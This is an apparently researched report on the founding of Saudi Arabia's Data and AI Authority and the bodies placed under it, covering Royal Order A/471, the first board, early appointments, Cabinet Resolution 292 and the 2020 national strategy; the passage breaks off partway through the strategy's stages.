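# The Founding of the Saudi Data and AI Authority and its National Center for AI

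## The royal orders of 30 August 2019

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) is the Saudi government body in charge of data and artificial intelligence. King Salman bin Abdulaziz created it on 30 August 2019 by royal order No. A/471. In the same order he created two smaller bodies under it, the National Center for AI (NCAI) and the National Data Management Office (NDMO). He also placed the older National Information Center (NIC), which holds and runs government data systems, under the authority. The order's five clauses specify where the authority sits in the government and who chairs its board, but give very little detail about its work.

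### Offices and instruments

The Saudi king is head of state and, under Saudi Arabia's *Law of the Council of Ministries* (1993), also presides over the Council of Ministers, or Cabinet, as prime minister. King Salman held both offices in 2019. His son Mohammed bin Salman was crown prince, deputy prime minister and minister of defense. The opening pages of SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) list those titles and also name him chairman of SDAIA. In the 2019 orders, "the Prime Minister" therefore means the king and "the Deputy Prime Minister" means the crown prince. The king remained prime minister until September 2022, when he appointed his son to the office. Saudipedia's *Saudi Arabia's Council of Ministers* describes the appointment as an exception to the Basic Law of Governance, the kingdom's main constitutional document.

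Vision 2030 is the Saudi state's programme to make the economy less dependent on oil. Mohammed bin Salman launched it in 2016, and its plans cover new industries, tourism and the organization of the government.

Four kinds of legal instrument matter for the history of SDAIA. The definitions below follow the 1993 law and *What Is the Difference Between a Royal Order and a Supreme Order?* (2025), an entry in Saudipedia, an online encyclopedia about the kingdom. Two of them refer to the Shura Council, an appointed consultative assembly.

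| Instrument | How it comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Royal order | The king decides alone, as head of state, on a matter that has not gone to the Cabinet or the Shura Council | A/471, which created SDAIA |
| Royal decree | The king issues or amends a law, treaty or concession after the Cabinet has reviewed it, subject to the rules on the Shura Council's part | M/9 of 1391 AH, the law on the state audit bureau |
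| Supreme order | The prime minister issues it, or a deputy prime minister within his legal powers | No. 74167, on SDAIA's first board |
| Cabinet resolution | Ministers vote by majority, normally with two-thirds of them present, and the king's approval makes the result final | No. 495 of 1439 AH, on the NIC |

The letter before the number indicates whether a document is a royal order (*amr* in Arabic, hence A) or a royal decree (*marsum*, hence M). English usage is looser. Newspaper headlines use "royal decree" for almost anything the king signs, and even legal translations differ. In the 1993 version cited above, the king appoints ministers by "Royal Order", but in another English text, Saudi Arabia's *Law of the Council of Ministers*, he does so by "Royal Decree". The Arabic is clear in SDAIA's case. Its *الإطار الوطني للمعايير المهنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي*, a framework of professional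 standards for people who work with data and AI, traces the authority to *al-amr al-malaki* (the royal order) No. A/471.

The Cabinet could also have created SDAIA by resolution, since Article 24 of the 1993 law lets it establish and organize public institutions. By issuing a royal order, the king settled the matter first and left the Cabinet to fill in the details. This choice affected the sequence of steps far more than who had the last word, because the king presided over the Cabinet and its resolutions needed his approval. *A Brief Overview of the Saudi Arabian Legal System* (Ansary, 2008) describes a monarch with a major and independent rule-making power, free to reject what either council proposes.

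### Royal Order A/471, clause by clause

The king issued thirteen royal orders on Friday, 30 August 2019, numbered A/470 to A/482, and SDAIA was not the main news. Reuters' *Saudi Arabia splits industry and mining from energy ministry* led with the new Ministry of Industry and Mineral Resources, which took over part of a very large energy ministry, and with the replacement of the head of the royal court. Another order turned Riyadh's development authority into the Royal Commission for Riyadh City.

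Amlak's *Royal Decrees* (2019), on a Saudi news site, has a full but rough English translation of A/471. Saudi Gazette's *King Salman issues royal decrees* (2019), which credits the official Saudi Press Agency, has better English for the first two clauses and agrees with Amlak on their substance. The visible difference is that Saudi Gazette calls the new body a "commission" and Amlak calls it an "authority". Both words translate the Arabic *hay'a*, and SDAIA later settled on "authority". Saudi Gazette omitted the clauses on the NIC and the deadline, so this report relies on Amlak for their precise wording.

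The order is dated 29/12/1440 in the Islamic calendar. Its preamble lists the instruments the king had reviewed: the Basic Law, the Council of Ministers law, a royal order of 2017 (A/293) and Cabinet Resolution 495 of May 2018. The resolution, which concerned the NIC, is the preamble's only hint of the order's subject.

In Clause 1, the king established SDAIA as a body "directly linked to the Prime Minister", with no minister in between. This was unusual, at least by Ansary's account a decade earlier, in which most of the kingdom's independent agencies worked under the supervision of a particular ministry or government agency. But Amlak's *Custodian of the Two Holy Mosques issues a number of royal orders* shows that the Presidency of State Security, a domestic security body, is also linked to the prime minister.

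The same clause provides for a board of directors chaired by the deputy prime minister. The order does not name the crown prince, the king's son, who became chairman because he held that office. The prime minister, who was the king himself, appoints the other members. The king's order on the Riyadh commission provides for its board in nearly the same words, but has no phrase about a direct link to the prime minister.

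In clause 2, the king established a center, the NCAI, and an office, the NDMO, both "organizationally linked" to SDAIA. A body with this kind of link keeps its own name and head but sits under another body. The order does not define the phrase or specify how much freedom it allows. The NCAI's entire founding text is this one-sentence clause, which also covers the NDMO.

**Clause 3: the NIC and the interim rule.** The NIC received the same organizational link, but it was to keep exercising all its existing powers, tasks and responsibilities until the legal procedures were complete and the new bodies could exercise theirs. This interim rule was needed because, of the four bodies in the order, only the NIC had staff and running systems on 30 August 2019, and other parts of the government depended on them. Without the rule, a reader could have taken the order to mean that the NIC's powers had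 already passed to an authority that was not yet operating.

Arab News' *King Salman issues royal decrees, including creation of industry and resources ministry* (2019) omitted the NIC from this passage, so the new bodies seem to "continue" to exercise their full authority, which makes no sense. Amlak's version does make sense, but the clause covers only the interim. Later documents would have to settle whether the NIC would then keep its powers, share them or hand some of them over.

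In clause 4, the king gave the Bureau of Experts, the Cabinet's legal drafting office, ninety days from the date of the order to prepare "the necessary organizational arrangements" and complete the procedures. That period ended on 28 November 2019, and the Cabinet approved the arrangements in December.

The clause required the Bureau to coordinate with the NIC and named no other partner. In the orders on Riyadh and the industry ministry, the king told the Bureau to work with "the relevant authorities" in general. Besides the Bureau, the NIC was therefore the only agency assured a part in drafting SDAIA's rules, which would soon apply to it. Its new director, Abdullah Alghamdi, was appointed by another order the same day. This does not prove that the NIC shaped the rules to its liking, but it was better placed to do so than any ministry with an interest in data.

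Clause 5, the last, sends the order to the competent authorities "for approval and implementation", in Amlak's translation. The word "approval" does not mean that anyone could refuse, since all thirteen orders close with the same sentence, including those in which the king simply dismissed an official.

### Supreme Order 74167 and the first board

Clause 1 left the choice of board members to the prime minister, and King Salman, who held that office, appointed them the same day in a second document. This was a supreme order. Amlak calls it a "Royal Decree" too, while Ajel's *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* (2019) is closer with "Supreme Decree No. (74167)". The use of a supreme order fits the king's two roles, since he created the authority as head of state and appointed its board as prime minister.

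Amlak and Ajel list the same eight members, all by post and none by name. Four held security posts:

- the minister of interior
- the national security adviser
- the head of general intelligence
- the head of state security

The other four ran economic ministries:

- commerce and investment
- finance
- communications and information technology
- economy and planning

The communications minister fits better in the second group because his ministry dealt with industry and infrastructure, though he could count as a technical member instead.

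The king also filled the board of the Riyadh commission on the same day, with Supreme Order 74166. Five of SDAIA's eight members, the interior minister and all four economic ministers, had seats on that board too. They seem to be the people the king would put on the board of any large national project. The other three, the national security adviser and the heads of the two intelligence and security services, had no seat on the Riyadh board, so their presence was particular to SDAIA.

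SDAIA's first board looks like a mix of two types found at other Saudi bodies that deal with information, one weighted toward security and the other toward economic policy. The National Cybersecurity Authority's *Members of the Board* includes the heads of state security and general intelligence and senior officials from the interior and defense ministries. The minister of economy and planning chairs the board of the General Authority for Statistics, which also includes the ministers of energy and finance. Both lists are recent, so they are only a loose guide to 2019.

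The even split suggests that the king regarded state data as both a security and an economic matter and wanted both sides of the government represented from the start, but it supports few conclusions beyond that. The chairman was also minister of defense, which would bring the security posts to five of nine, but he led Vision 2030 as well. The supreme order, as published, has no rules on voting or quorum, so the number of seats is little guide to who prevailed when members disagreed.

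The presence of two intelligence chiefs on the list of members is consistent with SDAIA having been created for surveillance. It is equally consistent with the security agencies having used or supplied much of the data in the NIC's systems, and the king not wanting to move those systems without giving the agencies a say. The list is therefore not evidence that SDAIA's purpose was surveillance, and deciding between the two explanations would require knowing what the authority then did with the data.

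The ministers of health and education had no seat on the board, although their ministries hold some of the largest sets of records on Saudi residents. The board also had no seats for universities, companies or independent experts, or for the heads of the NIC, the NCAI or the NDMO. Its members were senior officials who could make commitments for their own agencies, and technical knowledge would have to come from the staff.

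### What the order left out

Ansary wrote that the function, structure and power of each Saudi agency come from its founding instrument. A/471 covers only the structure. It does not list tasks for SDAIA or the NCAI, or define "data" or "artificial intelligence". It does not establish the post of president, the official who runs the authority day to day while the chairman heads the board. It also provides no budget or source of income, and grants no power to fine or compel anyone.

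Some of this is normal, since royal orders tend to be brief. But the order on the industry ministry, A/472, was more detailed. The king transferred responsibility for industry and mineral resources to the new ministry and told the Bureau of Experts to sort out the employees, jobs, property and funds that would go with it. He also set the start of the next fiscal year as the date the ministry would begin work, whereas SDAIA got a deadline for the paperwork but no opening date.

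The difference probably arose because industry and mining already had a ministry, which the king was dividing, while nobody in the Saudi government had yet held general responsibility for AI. There was nothing to transfer except the NIC, and he chose to leave its arrangements unchanged for the time being. In its framework of professional standards, SDAIA now describes itself as the national reference on the regulation, development and handling of data and AI. The framework cites the order as the authority's origin, but the order contains none of this very broad mandate.

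The stated reason is just as thin. The king acted, in Amlak's translation, on "what is required by the public interest". This stock phrase also introduces the order on the industry ministry, and a version of it appears in his December 2018 order re-forming the Cabinet, as quoted in *King Salman issues Royal Decrees* from WAM, the Emirati state news agency. The preamble to the Riyadh order is more specific, citing his wish to advance the city in a manner that befits a capital.

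A/471 does not mention Vision 2030 either. People who commented on the order made the connection. Abdullah Al-Sawaha, the communications minister and one of the eight board members, said the AI center was in line with the programme's objectives, TahawulTech reported.

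## The three bodies placed under the authority

Royal Order A/471 put three bodies under SDAIA without describing their work. SDAIA described it fourteen months later, in its national strategy of October 2020. The NIC stores government data and runs the systems that depend on it. The NDMO writes the rules for data and checks whether government agencies comply. The NCAI works on AI itself by coordinating research, developing software and training people. The strategy calls all three SDAIA's "child entities" and leaves setting the national agenda to SDAIA itself.

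### The National Information Center

The Saudi government set up the National Information Center (NIC) in 1979 as the "Computer Center" to carry out an information system project for the Interior Ministry, Saudi Gazette reports. The government renamed it the General Administration of Central Information a year later and gave it its present name in 1982, according to Saudipedia's *National Information Center* (2021).

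Published accounts disagree about who controlled the NIC just before August 2019. Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025) lists only the Interior Ministry as its earlier parent body, omitting two years under the Presidency of State Security. King Salman created the Presidency on 20 July 2017. He moved the NIC there from the Interior Ministry, along with the domestic intelligence service and several special forces, as Arab News' *Saudi Arabia forms new apparatus of state security* (2017) reported at the time. The Arabic text of Noon Post's *القرارات الملكية السعودية* (2017) also lists the NIC among the transferred bodies. Eye of Riyadh, a Saudi website, dates the NIC's departure from State Security to 31 August 2019, the day after the king created SDAIA.

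Royal Order A/293, listed in A/471's preamble, is almost certainly the order that moved the NIC. The 2017 press reports do not give its number, but A/293 is dated 26/10/1438 AH (20 July 2017), and of the orders reported that day, only those on State Security concerned the center. A small doubt remains because the reports differ on how many orders there were. GDN Online's *Saudi King sets up State Security Presidency* describes one order creating the presidency and another transferring agencies to it, while Noon Post treats them as a single order. Both accounts place the NIC under State Security.

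Cabinet Resolution 495, also cited in that preamble, followed in May 2018. In Amlak's text of the order appointing Abdullah Alghamdi as the center's director, the king cited the resolution again, so it was probably the NIC's charter at the time. If Eye of Riyadh's dates are right, the resolution did not return the center to the Interior Ministry.

The interior minister and the head of state security, who both sat on SDAIA's first board, led the two agencies that had owned the NIC. That makes it a little more likely that the king appointed them to the board because their agencies relied on the NIC's systems.

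The center now operates and develops Absher, the portal where residents renew passports and other official documents, and Nafath, a single login for government websites. It also runs a government cloud called Deem and the National Data Bank, which gathers data from different agencies in one place. Saudipedia reports that by early 2021 the bank's central store held data from more than 240 systems and more than forty government entities, and that agencies could use more than 250 data-sharing services through an online marketplace.

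These numbers are large, but they fall short of SDAIA's claim in the 2020 strategy that the NIC was hosting all government data. Saudipedia's 2025 entry describes the NIC as the only body with the right to store government data, but gives the number of government entities using Deem as forty. The Saudi state has many more ministries, authorities and centers than that, so the NIC seems to store data for far fewer of them than its legal right covers.

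The NIC also analyses the data it stores. Its Estishraf unit uses government data and AI to advise senior officials on their priorities. In the 2020 strategy, SDAIA named the NIC, not the NCAI, as the government's main provider of AI-based insights.

### The National Data Management Office

The NDMO sets rules for national data. SDAIA's strategy makes it responsible for managing that data as an asset, developing standards, policies and regulations, and "driving compliance" with them. It does not hold the data, and the NDMO's policies apply even to agencies that have never dealt with the NIC's cloud.

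In September 2020 SDAIA adopted five policies on national data, which Saudipedia lists:

- **Data classification** sorts data into four levels: top secret, secret, restricted and public.
- **Personal data protection** covers information about individuals.
- **Data sharing** is meant to reduce duplication between agencies and the number of competing sources for the same fact.
- **Freedom of information** regulates the right to obtain public information from government entities.
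- **Open data** makes data available to outside users.

A file has to be classified before an official can tell whether to share or publish it. A hospital's opening hours and patient list may sit on the same server, but only the opening hours belong at the public level, which is the lowest. Both the freedom of information policy, under which people request information, and the open data policy, under which agencies publish it without a request, concern this level.

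SDAIA also planned in its strategy to publish all government data by default after 2025, with exceptions for security, data protection and privacy. Agencies, which had previously needed a reason to release a dataset, would then need one to keep it closed.

The policies adopted in September 2020 look like a first version. In October, SDAIA still described the NDMO as developing frameworks on data privacy and freedom of information, and the kingdom's data protection law came later.

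Since A/471 provided no power to fine, the office's early influence over a reluctant ministry must have depended partly on SDAIA's position in the government. The strategy emphasizes that position, claiming that very few entities in the world report so directly to their country's highest authority.

### The National Center for AI

The NCAI has very little legal basis beyond its single clause in A/471. Cabinet Resolution No. 292, which followed in December 2019, made SDAIA the main authority for all data and AI matters, including regulation, development and oversight, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. In its framework of professional standards, SDAIA likewise claims *ikhtisas asil*, or original competence, in data and AI operations, research and innovation. Under that wording, SDAIA is legally responsible for AI research, and the NCAI does the work on its behalf.

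The best early statement of the NCAI's mandate is a line in SDAIA's 2020 strategy, a policy document rather than a law. According to the strategy, the NCAI "will drive AI strategy execution", coordinate research, develop AI solutions and build expertise. SDAIA used the future tense for the NCAI but the present tense for the NIC and the NDMO.

Within days of the order, Al-Sawaha, the communications minister, said the center would help improve performance through AI and big data (Arab News, 2019). He also expected AI to make public services more innovative and to create opportunities for entrepreneurs and young people. These were general hopes for the technology and gave the center no duties. Yaser Al-Onaizan, who later ran the NCAI, was more concrete in *The Best Is Yet To Come*, an interview published by the organizers of LEAP, a large Saudi technology fair: "Our mandate is to prioritize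 use cases, develop national solutions, and upskill talent."

Al-Onaizan's version overlaps with the strategy on software and training. It omits research and carrying out the national AI strategy, and adds choosing which uses of AI should come first. He may have been summarizing, but the center has no published statute against which outsiders could check either version.

#### Its heads

In October 2019 the king named heads for SDAIA, the NIC and the NDMO, but Saudi Gazette (2019) lists none for the NCAI. The first NCAI head on public record is Majid Al-Tuwaijri, whom Arab News' *Dr. Majid Mohammed Al-Tuwaijri* (2020) described in late September 2020 as the center's recently appointed "supervisor". The NCAI therefore seems to have gone most of its first year without a publicly named head.

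Al-Tuwaijri was a computer engineer with a doctorate from the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, and had spent most of his career in hospital technology. He was chief information officer of the National Guard's health service from 1997 to 2013, and helped found the Saudi Association for Health Informatics in 2005. Saudi Gazette's *SDAIA, KAUST sign MoU to develop AI research and innovation* (2021) gives his title at the NCAI as chief executive, but Al Majalla's interview *In the age of AI*, published two years later, again gives it as supervisor.

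Al-Onaizan joined in January 2022 as deputy chief executive and chief scientist and became chief executive in November 2023, according to LEAP's *Yaser Al-Onaizan*. He had worked on language technology at Amazon after fifteen years at IBM. The profile credits him with a team of more than 600 scientists and engineers building the ALLaM family of Arabic language models. He has since moved to the Saudi AI company Humain as deputy chief executive, according to Constellation Research's *Yaser Al-Onalzan*. The center's best-known work included several health projects under Al-Tuwaijri and a national language model under Al-Onaizan.

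#### Its early work

Much of the early activity took place in joint centers that SDAIA set up with a ministry or university that had its own data, researchers or problems to solve. In January 2021 SDAIA signed a memorandum with the Energy Ministry, and the two set up an AI center for energy. Al-Tuwaijri told Al Majalla that SDAIA had also worked on a system to forecast the output of solar and wind plants. Grid operators need such forecasts because the plants' output changes with the weather.

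In June 2021 Al-Tuwaijri signed an agreement with King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) for a joint research center. Its fields included health, energy, water, agriculture and natural language processing. In its report on the signing, Saudi Gazette called the NCAI the "innovative arm" of SDAIA. KAUST says the center funds applied AI research at the university on problems that SDAIA and its Saudi partners face, and runs practical training. Its scope is much narrower than a general research program's because the partners' needs determine the topics.

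In September 2022, SDAIA announced another joint center with King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals (KFUPM), according to OECD's *Joint Research Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Al-Tuwaijri, as chief executive of the NCAI, speaks for the government side on KFUPM's *JRC-AI Messages*, a page of welcome notes.

Several pieces of software also date from Al-Tuwaijri's time. Sawtak transcribes speech in standard Arabic and local dialects. Sidra uses satellite images and soil data, such as salinity and moisture, to predict where crops or seeds would grow best. SDAIA and the Health Ministry worked with the King Khaled Eye Specialist Hospital to test a system that examines photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can cause blindness.

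By the time of the LEAP interview, the eye project was in clinical trials at thirteen clinics, according to Al-Onaizan. He estimated that Saudi Arabia had about four million diabetics and that 20% of them, or some 800,000 people, develop the eye condition. Screening on that scale would take a great deal of specialists' time, so there is a strong case for automating the first look. "We haven't seen significant AI applications deployed yet," he said of the country as a whole, though he expected results within a year or two. He also described AI transcription for the roughly 10,000 court sessions held online each day, but did not say what share of them used it.

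Public sources contain little about the NCAI's own role. Speaking to Al Majalla as head of the center, Al-Tuwaijri credited nearly every project to SDAIA. He signed the KAUST agreement, but the parties to it were SDAIA and the university. None of these accounts includes a budget for the center, a staff count for its first two years, or accuracy figures for Sawtak, Sidra or the eye screening. The joint centers and the software existed, but it is impossible to tell from these accounts how much the NCAI's own staff contributed to them.

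### What "organizationally linked" means

The center's legal form is part of the difficulty. The phrase "organizationally linked" (*yartabit tanzimiyyan* in Arabic) is common in Saudi administrative law, and the founding texts of other bodies show how much it leaves unspecified.

The National Debt Management Center is a useful comparison because the Cabinet approved its statute in October 2019, only weeks after A/471. Article 2, which the Saudi justice ministry's journal printed in full, grants the center independent legal personality and financial and administrative independence, and in the same sentence links it organizationally to the finance minister. Legal personality means a body can sign contracts, own property and go to court in its own name. A linked body can therefore be quite independent if its statute grants that independence.

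Who a body reports to also matters. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that the Cabinet amended the rules of a national mental health center to link it to the health minister instead of the Health Ministry, and to provide for its own annual budget. A center with this arrangement answers directly to the minister rather than to lower officials in the ministry.

The International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE), which works in Riyadh under the auspices of UNESCO, is the most independent of these bodies. Its 23-article statute gives it legal personality and financial and administrative independence, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Publishes Statute for Riyadh-Based ICAIRE AI Center*.

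| Type of body | Legal personality | Money and administration | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged department | None of its own | Run by the parent | The parent's management |
| NCAI and NDMO under A/471 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | SDAIA |
| National Debt Management Center | Independent | Independent | Finance minister |
| ICAIRE | Its own | Independent | Works under UNESCO's auspices |

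On paper, the link establishes only who stands above the NCAI and the NDMO. Arab News reported that a royal order of May 2024 appointed Al-Rabdi bin Fahd Al-Rabdi as the new head of the NDMO. Royal appointment gives him some standing apart from SDAIA's president, who presumably cannot dismiss him alone. The NIC still had its own director, Esam Al-Wagait, in November 2025, though the Saudi Ministry of Education listed him as director of the center "at SDAIA".

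The accounts of Al-Tuwaijri's and Al-Onaizan's appointments to the NCAI do not mention a royal order. If SDAIA chose them itself, the center is the closest of the three bodies to an ordinary department, even though the same order links all three to SDAIA in the same way. The center's work is often credited to SDAIA, which fits that reading.

### An illustrative case: a model trained on school records

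In a hypothetical case, the Ministry of Education wants an AI model that identifies pupils at risk of dropping out and plans to train it on ten years of attendance records and exam marks.

The ministry would first classify the data under the NDMO's four levels. It would most likely assign the levels itself, since it knows what its records contain, and the NDMO would check that it had followed the policy. National averages could be public, but a file of names and marks would probably be restricted or higher. The policy on personal data would also apply to that file.

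The ministry collected the marks to run schools, and training a model is a different use. Okaz reports that SDAIA's board has approved general rules for such "secondary use". The rules supplement the data sharing policy and allow public and private bodies to share data for research, development or innovation if they observe certain controls.

The NIC would host the records, either in the National Data Bank or on the Deem cloud. If the ministry also needed another agency's data, such as family records, it would look in the NIC's marketplace. The NCAI would then help choose a method, train the model and test it, perhaps through a joint center like those for health and energy.

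The bodies' roles first overlap at the building stage, because Estishraf, inside the NIC, already uses AI to draw conclusions from government data. A ministry whose records sit in the NIC's systems might reasonably turn to the NIC and never approach the NCAI. Roles also overlap in data sharing. The NDMO sets the terms on which agencies exchange data, but the NIC runs the marketplace, so a cautious NIC could hold up a transfer that the policy allows. At least one senior official has worked at both the NIC and the NCAI. Hotham Altwaijry, a deputy chief executive of the NCAI, was previously an assistant director for digital identity at the NIC, according to the AI conference DeepFest.

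Supervision is the most awkward point. If the NIC or the NCAI mishandled the pupils' records, the NDMO would have to find another SDAIA body at fault. SDAIA's president would be responsible for both the project's success and the finding that it had broken the rules.

Sharing a parent authority does not guarantee that data will move easily, either. Al-Onaizan said at LEAP that Saudi Arabia had plenty of data but that "bureaucratic hurdles" made it harder to use for AI than it should be. He was then running the NCAI, which belonged to the same authority as the government's main data store and the office that writes its data rules.

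## From royal order to working authority, 2019 to 2020

For the first 54 days after King Salman created it, SDAIA had a chairman and eight other board members but no president to run it. He appointed one on 23 October 2019. Two months later the Cabinet approved the authority's organizational arrangements, which set out how it works. SDAIA introduced itself to the public in March 2020 and launched a national strategy that October. Its connection to Vision 2030 also developed in these months, more through speeches and policy documents than through law.

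### Alghamdi's two appointments

The king appointed Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi to two posts in less than two months. Royal Order A/482 of 30 August 2019 made him director of the NIC at a grade that Amlak translates as "the excellent rank", which is the grade of a Saudi deputy minister. He had no post in SDAIA itself until 23 October, when the king made him its president with the rank of minister.

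The Bureau of Experts had to coordinate with the NIC when it drafted SDAIA's rules. Alghamdi headed the NIC for the first 54 of the 90 days allowed for the work and SDAIA for the last 36, so he was well placed to influence the draft throughout.

GDN Online reported that Alghamdi had become SDAIA's "chairman", which was the crown prince's position. The mistake is understandable because the Arabic *ra'is* can mean president, chairman or head. Okaz distinguishes their posts by calling Alghamdi *ra'is* of the authority and the crown prince *ra'is* of its board of directors. Alghamdi still held his post in 2026, when he thanked the king and the crown prince for the Cabinet's decision to name that year the kingdom's Year of AI.

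Al-Ghamdi's background was in software engineering. Arab News' *Abdullah bin Sharaf Al-Ghamdi* (2019) lists a degree in information systems from King Saud University in Riyadh (1991), and a master's (1993) and doctorate (1997) from the University of Sheffield. Until 2010 he was a consultant to the British defense company BAE Systems on military command and intelligence systems. He then became a professor at King Saud University and founded its software engineering department. The profile describes him as the first Saudi to hold a professorship in the field, and mentions no senior government post before August 2019.

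### The other October appointments

On the same day, the king named Saleh Al-Othaim as Alghamdi's deputy and Esam Al-Wagait as the NIC's new director. He also appointed the first head of the NDMO, whose name differs between English-language reports. Saudi Gazette's *Faisal Bin Farhan new foreign minister; Saleh Al-Jasser minister of transport* (2019) has "Tareq Al-Shadai" and GDN Online has "Tareq bin Abdullah Al Enazi", though both credit the Saudi Press Agency.

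The usual form of his name is Tariq bin Abdullah Al-Sheddi. The Saudi Institute of Public Administration uses it in *His Excellency Dr. Tariq bin Abdullah Al-Sheddi*, which gives 23 October 2019 as the start of his NDMO presidency. "Al-Shadai" is another spelling. "Al Enazi" is either a mistake or a tribal name that he does not normally use.

Al-Sheddi knew the NIC better than anyone else on the list. According to Arab News' *Tariq Al-Sheddi, head of the National Data Management Office* (2019), he was its director general from 2014 to 2017 and general supervisor in 2018 and 2019. Before that, he spent six years advising the head of the Mabahith, the secret police. When he took over the NDMO, Arab News still listed him as a deputy for planning and development at the Presidency of State Security.

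The king had thus put the former head of the government's main data store in charge of the office that writes the data rules. Al-Sheddi knew what the store contained and which agencies used it, so he could write rules that its staff could follow. But he would also have to check compliance in systems he had recently managed. His security career is weaker evidence of SDAIA's purpose than it may seem, because anyone who had run the NIC under its earlier parent bodies would have a similar record.

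Al-Wagait had a more civilian background. Arab News' *Esam Al-Wagait, director of Saudi Arabia's National Information Center* (2019) describes him as a former dean at King Saud University and a deputy minister at the Foreign Ministry from 2016 to 2018. He then led the National Digitization Unit until he moved to the NIC. He, Alghamdi and Al-Sheddi all earned their first computing degrees at King Saud University.

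With no head yet named for the NCAI, the king had found leaders for the data side of the authority before the AI side.

### The Cabinet approves the arrangements

The Cabinet approved SDAIA's organizational arrangements on 24 December 2019, with the king presiding. In the Saudi Press Agency's *Custodian of the Two Holy Mosques Chairs Cabinet's Session* (2019), the decision is the thirteenth of fourteen and takes up one sentence, just before a list of civil service promotions.

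The agency gave no resolution number, but Gowling WLG's *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations* dates Resolution No. 292 to the same day, 27/4/1441 AH. The Cabinet announced only one decision about SDAIA that day, so No. 292 is almost certainly the resolution that approved the arrangements.

#### Did the Bureau miss its deadline?

The approval came 116 days after the royal order and 26 days after the ninety-day period ended. The Council of Economic and Development Affairs, which reviews economic policy for the Cabinet, had recommended the arrangements on 5 December (8/4/1441 AH), 97 days after the order, according to an Arabic report of the session by the Saudi news site Alkhafji News.

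| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 2019 | 0 | The king issues Royal Order A/471 |
| 23 October | 54 | The king appoints SDAIA's president |
| 28 November | 90 | The Bureau's period ends |
| 5 December | 97 | The economic council recommends the arrangements |
| 24 December | 116 | The Cabinet approves them |

The deadline for the "necessary procedures" more plausibly covered the Bureau's drafting than the Cabinet's vote, since the Bureau could hardly have controlled the Cabinet's agenda. A draft finished by 28 November could easily have reached the economic council a week later. If the procedures did include the vote, the Bureau was late, but the delay had little practical effect because the interim rule kept the NIC working in the meantime.

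The Cabinet approved SDAIA's arrangements 19 days after the council's recommendation, faster than two other decisions in the same session. A change to the board of King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology (KACST), the state science agency, came 89 days after its recommendation, and a decision on the Saudi Space Commission's board took 68 days. Three cases are a small sample, but they suggest that SDAIA had some priority.

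#### The powers

SDAIA describes itself as the competent authority for data, including big data, and AI, and as the national reference on both. It also claims original competence in research and other fields, which presumably means it can work in them without another agency's permission.

Tomorrow.City's *SDAIA national reference in the field of data and AI* translates the Arabic *tanzim* in this description as "organization", but the word can also mean "regulation". The difference matters because a regulator can set binding rules, while an agency that organizes data might only coordinate the work of others. Gowling WLG reads Resolution 292 as referring to regulation and also mentions coordination across sectors.

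These responsibilities are broad, and none of the three accounts mentions a power to fine, an inspection procedure or a source of income. The breadth has still been useful to SDAIA, which relied on the same resolution, by then more than six years old, when it issued a national framework for managing AI risks in April 2026. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia launches national AI risk framework* describes the framework as a common method for government and private organizations, so SDAIA evidently thinks its remit includes companies.

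SDAIA's responsibility for AI research also overlapped with the work of KACST, which had its own center for data analytics and AI. The Cabinet's decision of 24 December made the deputy prime minister, who was also the crown prince, chairman of KACST's board. He would therefore chair both agencies and could settle research disputes between them himself.

### The public launch in March 2020

SDAIA presented its name and logo to ministers and senior officials on 4 March 2020 at the Ritz-Carlton in Riyadh. The event's theme was "Data is the Oil of the 21st Century", according to the authority's press release (PR Newswire, 2020).

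Arab News' *Artificial Intelligence to add more than $133bn to Saudi Arabia's GDP* (2020) reports Alghamdi's announcement that the National Data Bank had brought together more than 80 government datasets, or 30% of the government's digital assets. SDAIA also planned to merge 83 data centers, owned by more than forty government bodies, into one of the region's largest clouds. Both projects depended on the NIC, so the authority could show progress in its first six months mainly because it had taken over a working organization.

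Those projects grew, and by October 2025 the data bank held more than 150 datasets and the government cloud hosted over 149 data centers, according to Saudipedia.

SDAIA's economic claims were much less certain. It valued the country's data and AI economy at SAR 15 to 20 billion and expected AI to add about SAR 500 billion to gross domestic product by 2030. If both figures measure the same thing, the sector would have to grow at least 25-fold in a decade, but the forecast may also include gains in industries that merely use AI. SDAIA also estimated that better use of data might bring the government more than SAR 40 billion in savings and extra revenue.

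The authority had planned to hold a Global AI Summit in Riyadh at the end of that month. It held the summit online in October instead and launched the national strategy there.

### How SDAIA became part of Vision 2030

Royal order A/471 does not mention Vision 2030. Al-Sawaha was the first to make the link, in remarks in Arab News about the AI center, not SDAIA as a whole. As a member of the new board, he had good reason to present the king's decision as part of the government's main programme. His statement is good evidence of how ministers understood the order, but weaker evidence of why the king issued it.

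The Cabinet's announcement in December did not strengthen the connection between SDAIA and Vision 2030. According to the Saudi Press Agency, the king spoke about Vision 2030 while discussing the state budget at the start of the session. The sentence on SDAIA gives no reason for the decision.

In March 2020, SDAIA stated in Zawya's *SDAIA launches brand identity and commits to data driven initiatives* that "close to 70%" of Vision 2030's 96 strategic goals were closely related to data and AI. The figure of 66 goals in later accounts probably comes from this statement, since 66 of 96 is 68.75%. Stone (2020), in *Saudi Arabia's king approves national artificial intelligence strategy*, wrote that SDAIA itself would work towards 66 goals, all about AI and data. That seems to be a misreading, because the 66 were existing Vision 2030 goals, in areas that could include health or housing, which SDAIA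 said were related to data and AI.

Even when read correctly, the figure proves little, because SDAIA did not explain what "closely related" meant and almost any government goal involves some data. A home ownership target needs housing statistics, for example, but a ministry could meet it without AI. SDAIA also had an interest in a high count, which supported the case for its own importance. Alghamdi was still citing the 70% share about eight years after Vision 2030 began, according to Bawaba AI's *The chief of Sadaia reveals artificial intelligence is linked to 70%*.

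In August 2020, within a year of SDAIA's founding, the king approved its national strategy. This tied SDAIA's work more firmly to Vision 2030, which became its official policy framework. In Argaam's *King Salman approves policy on data, artificial intelligence* (2020), Alghamdi says the strategy will help government programmes and business sectors carry out Vision 2030.

### The national strategy of October 2020

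SDAIA launched the strategy on 21 October 2020, the first day of the online summit. In SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020), the authority divided the long-term plan into three stages:

- until 2025, use data and AI for the national priorities in Vision 2030
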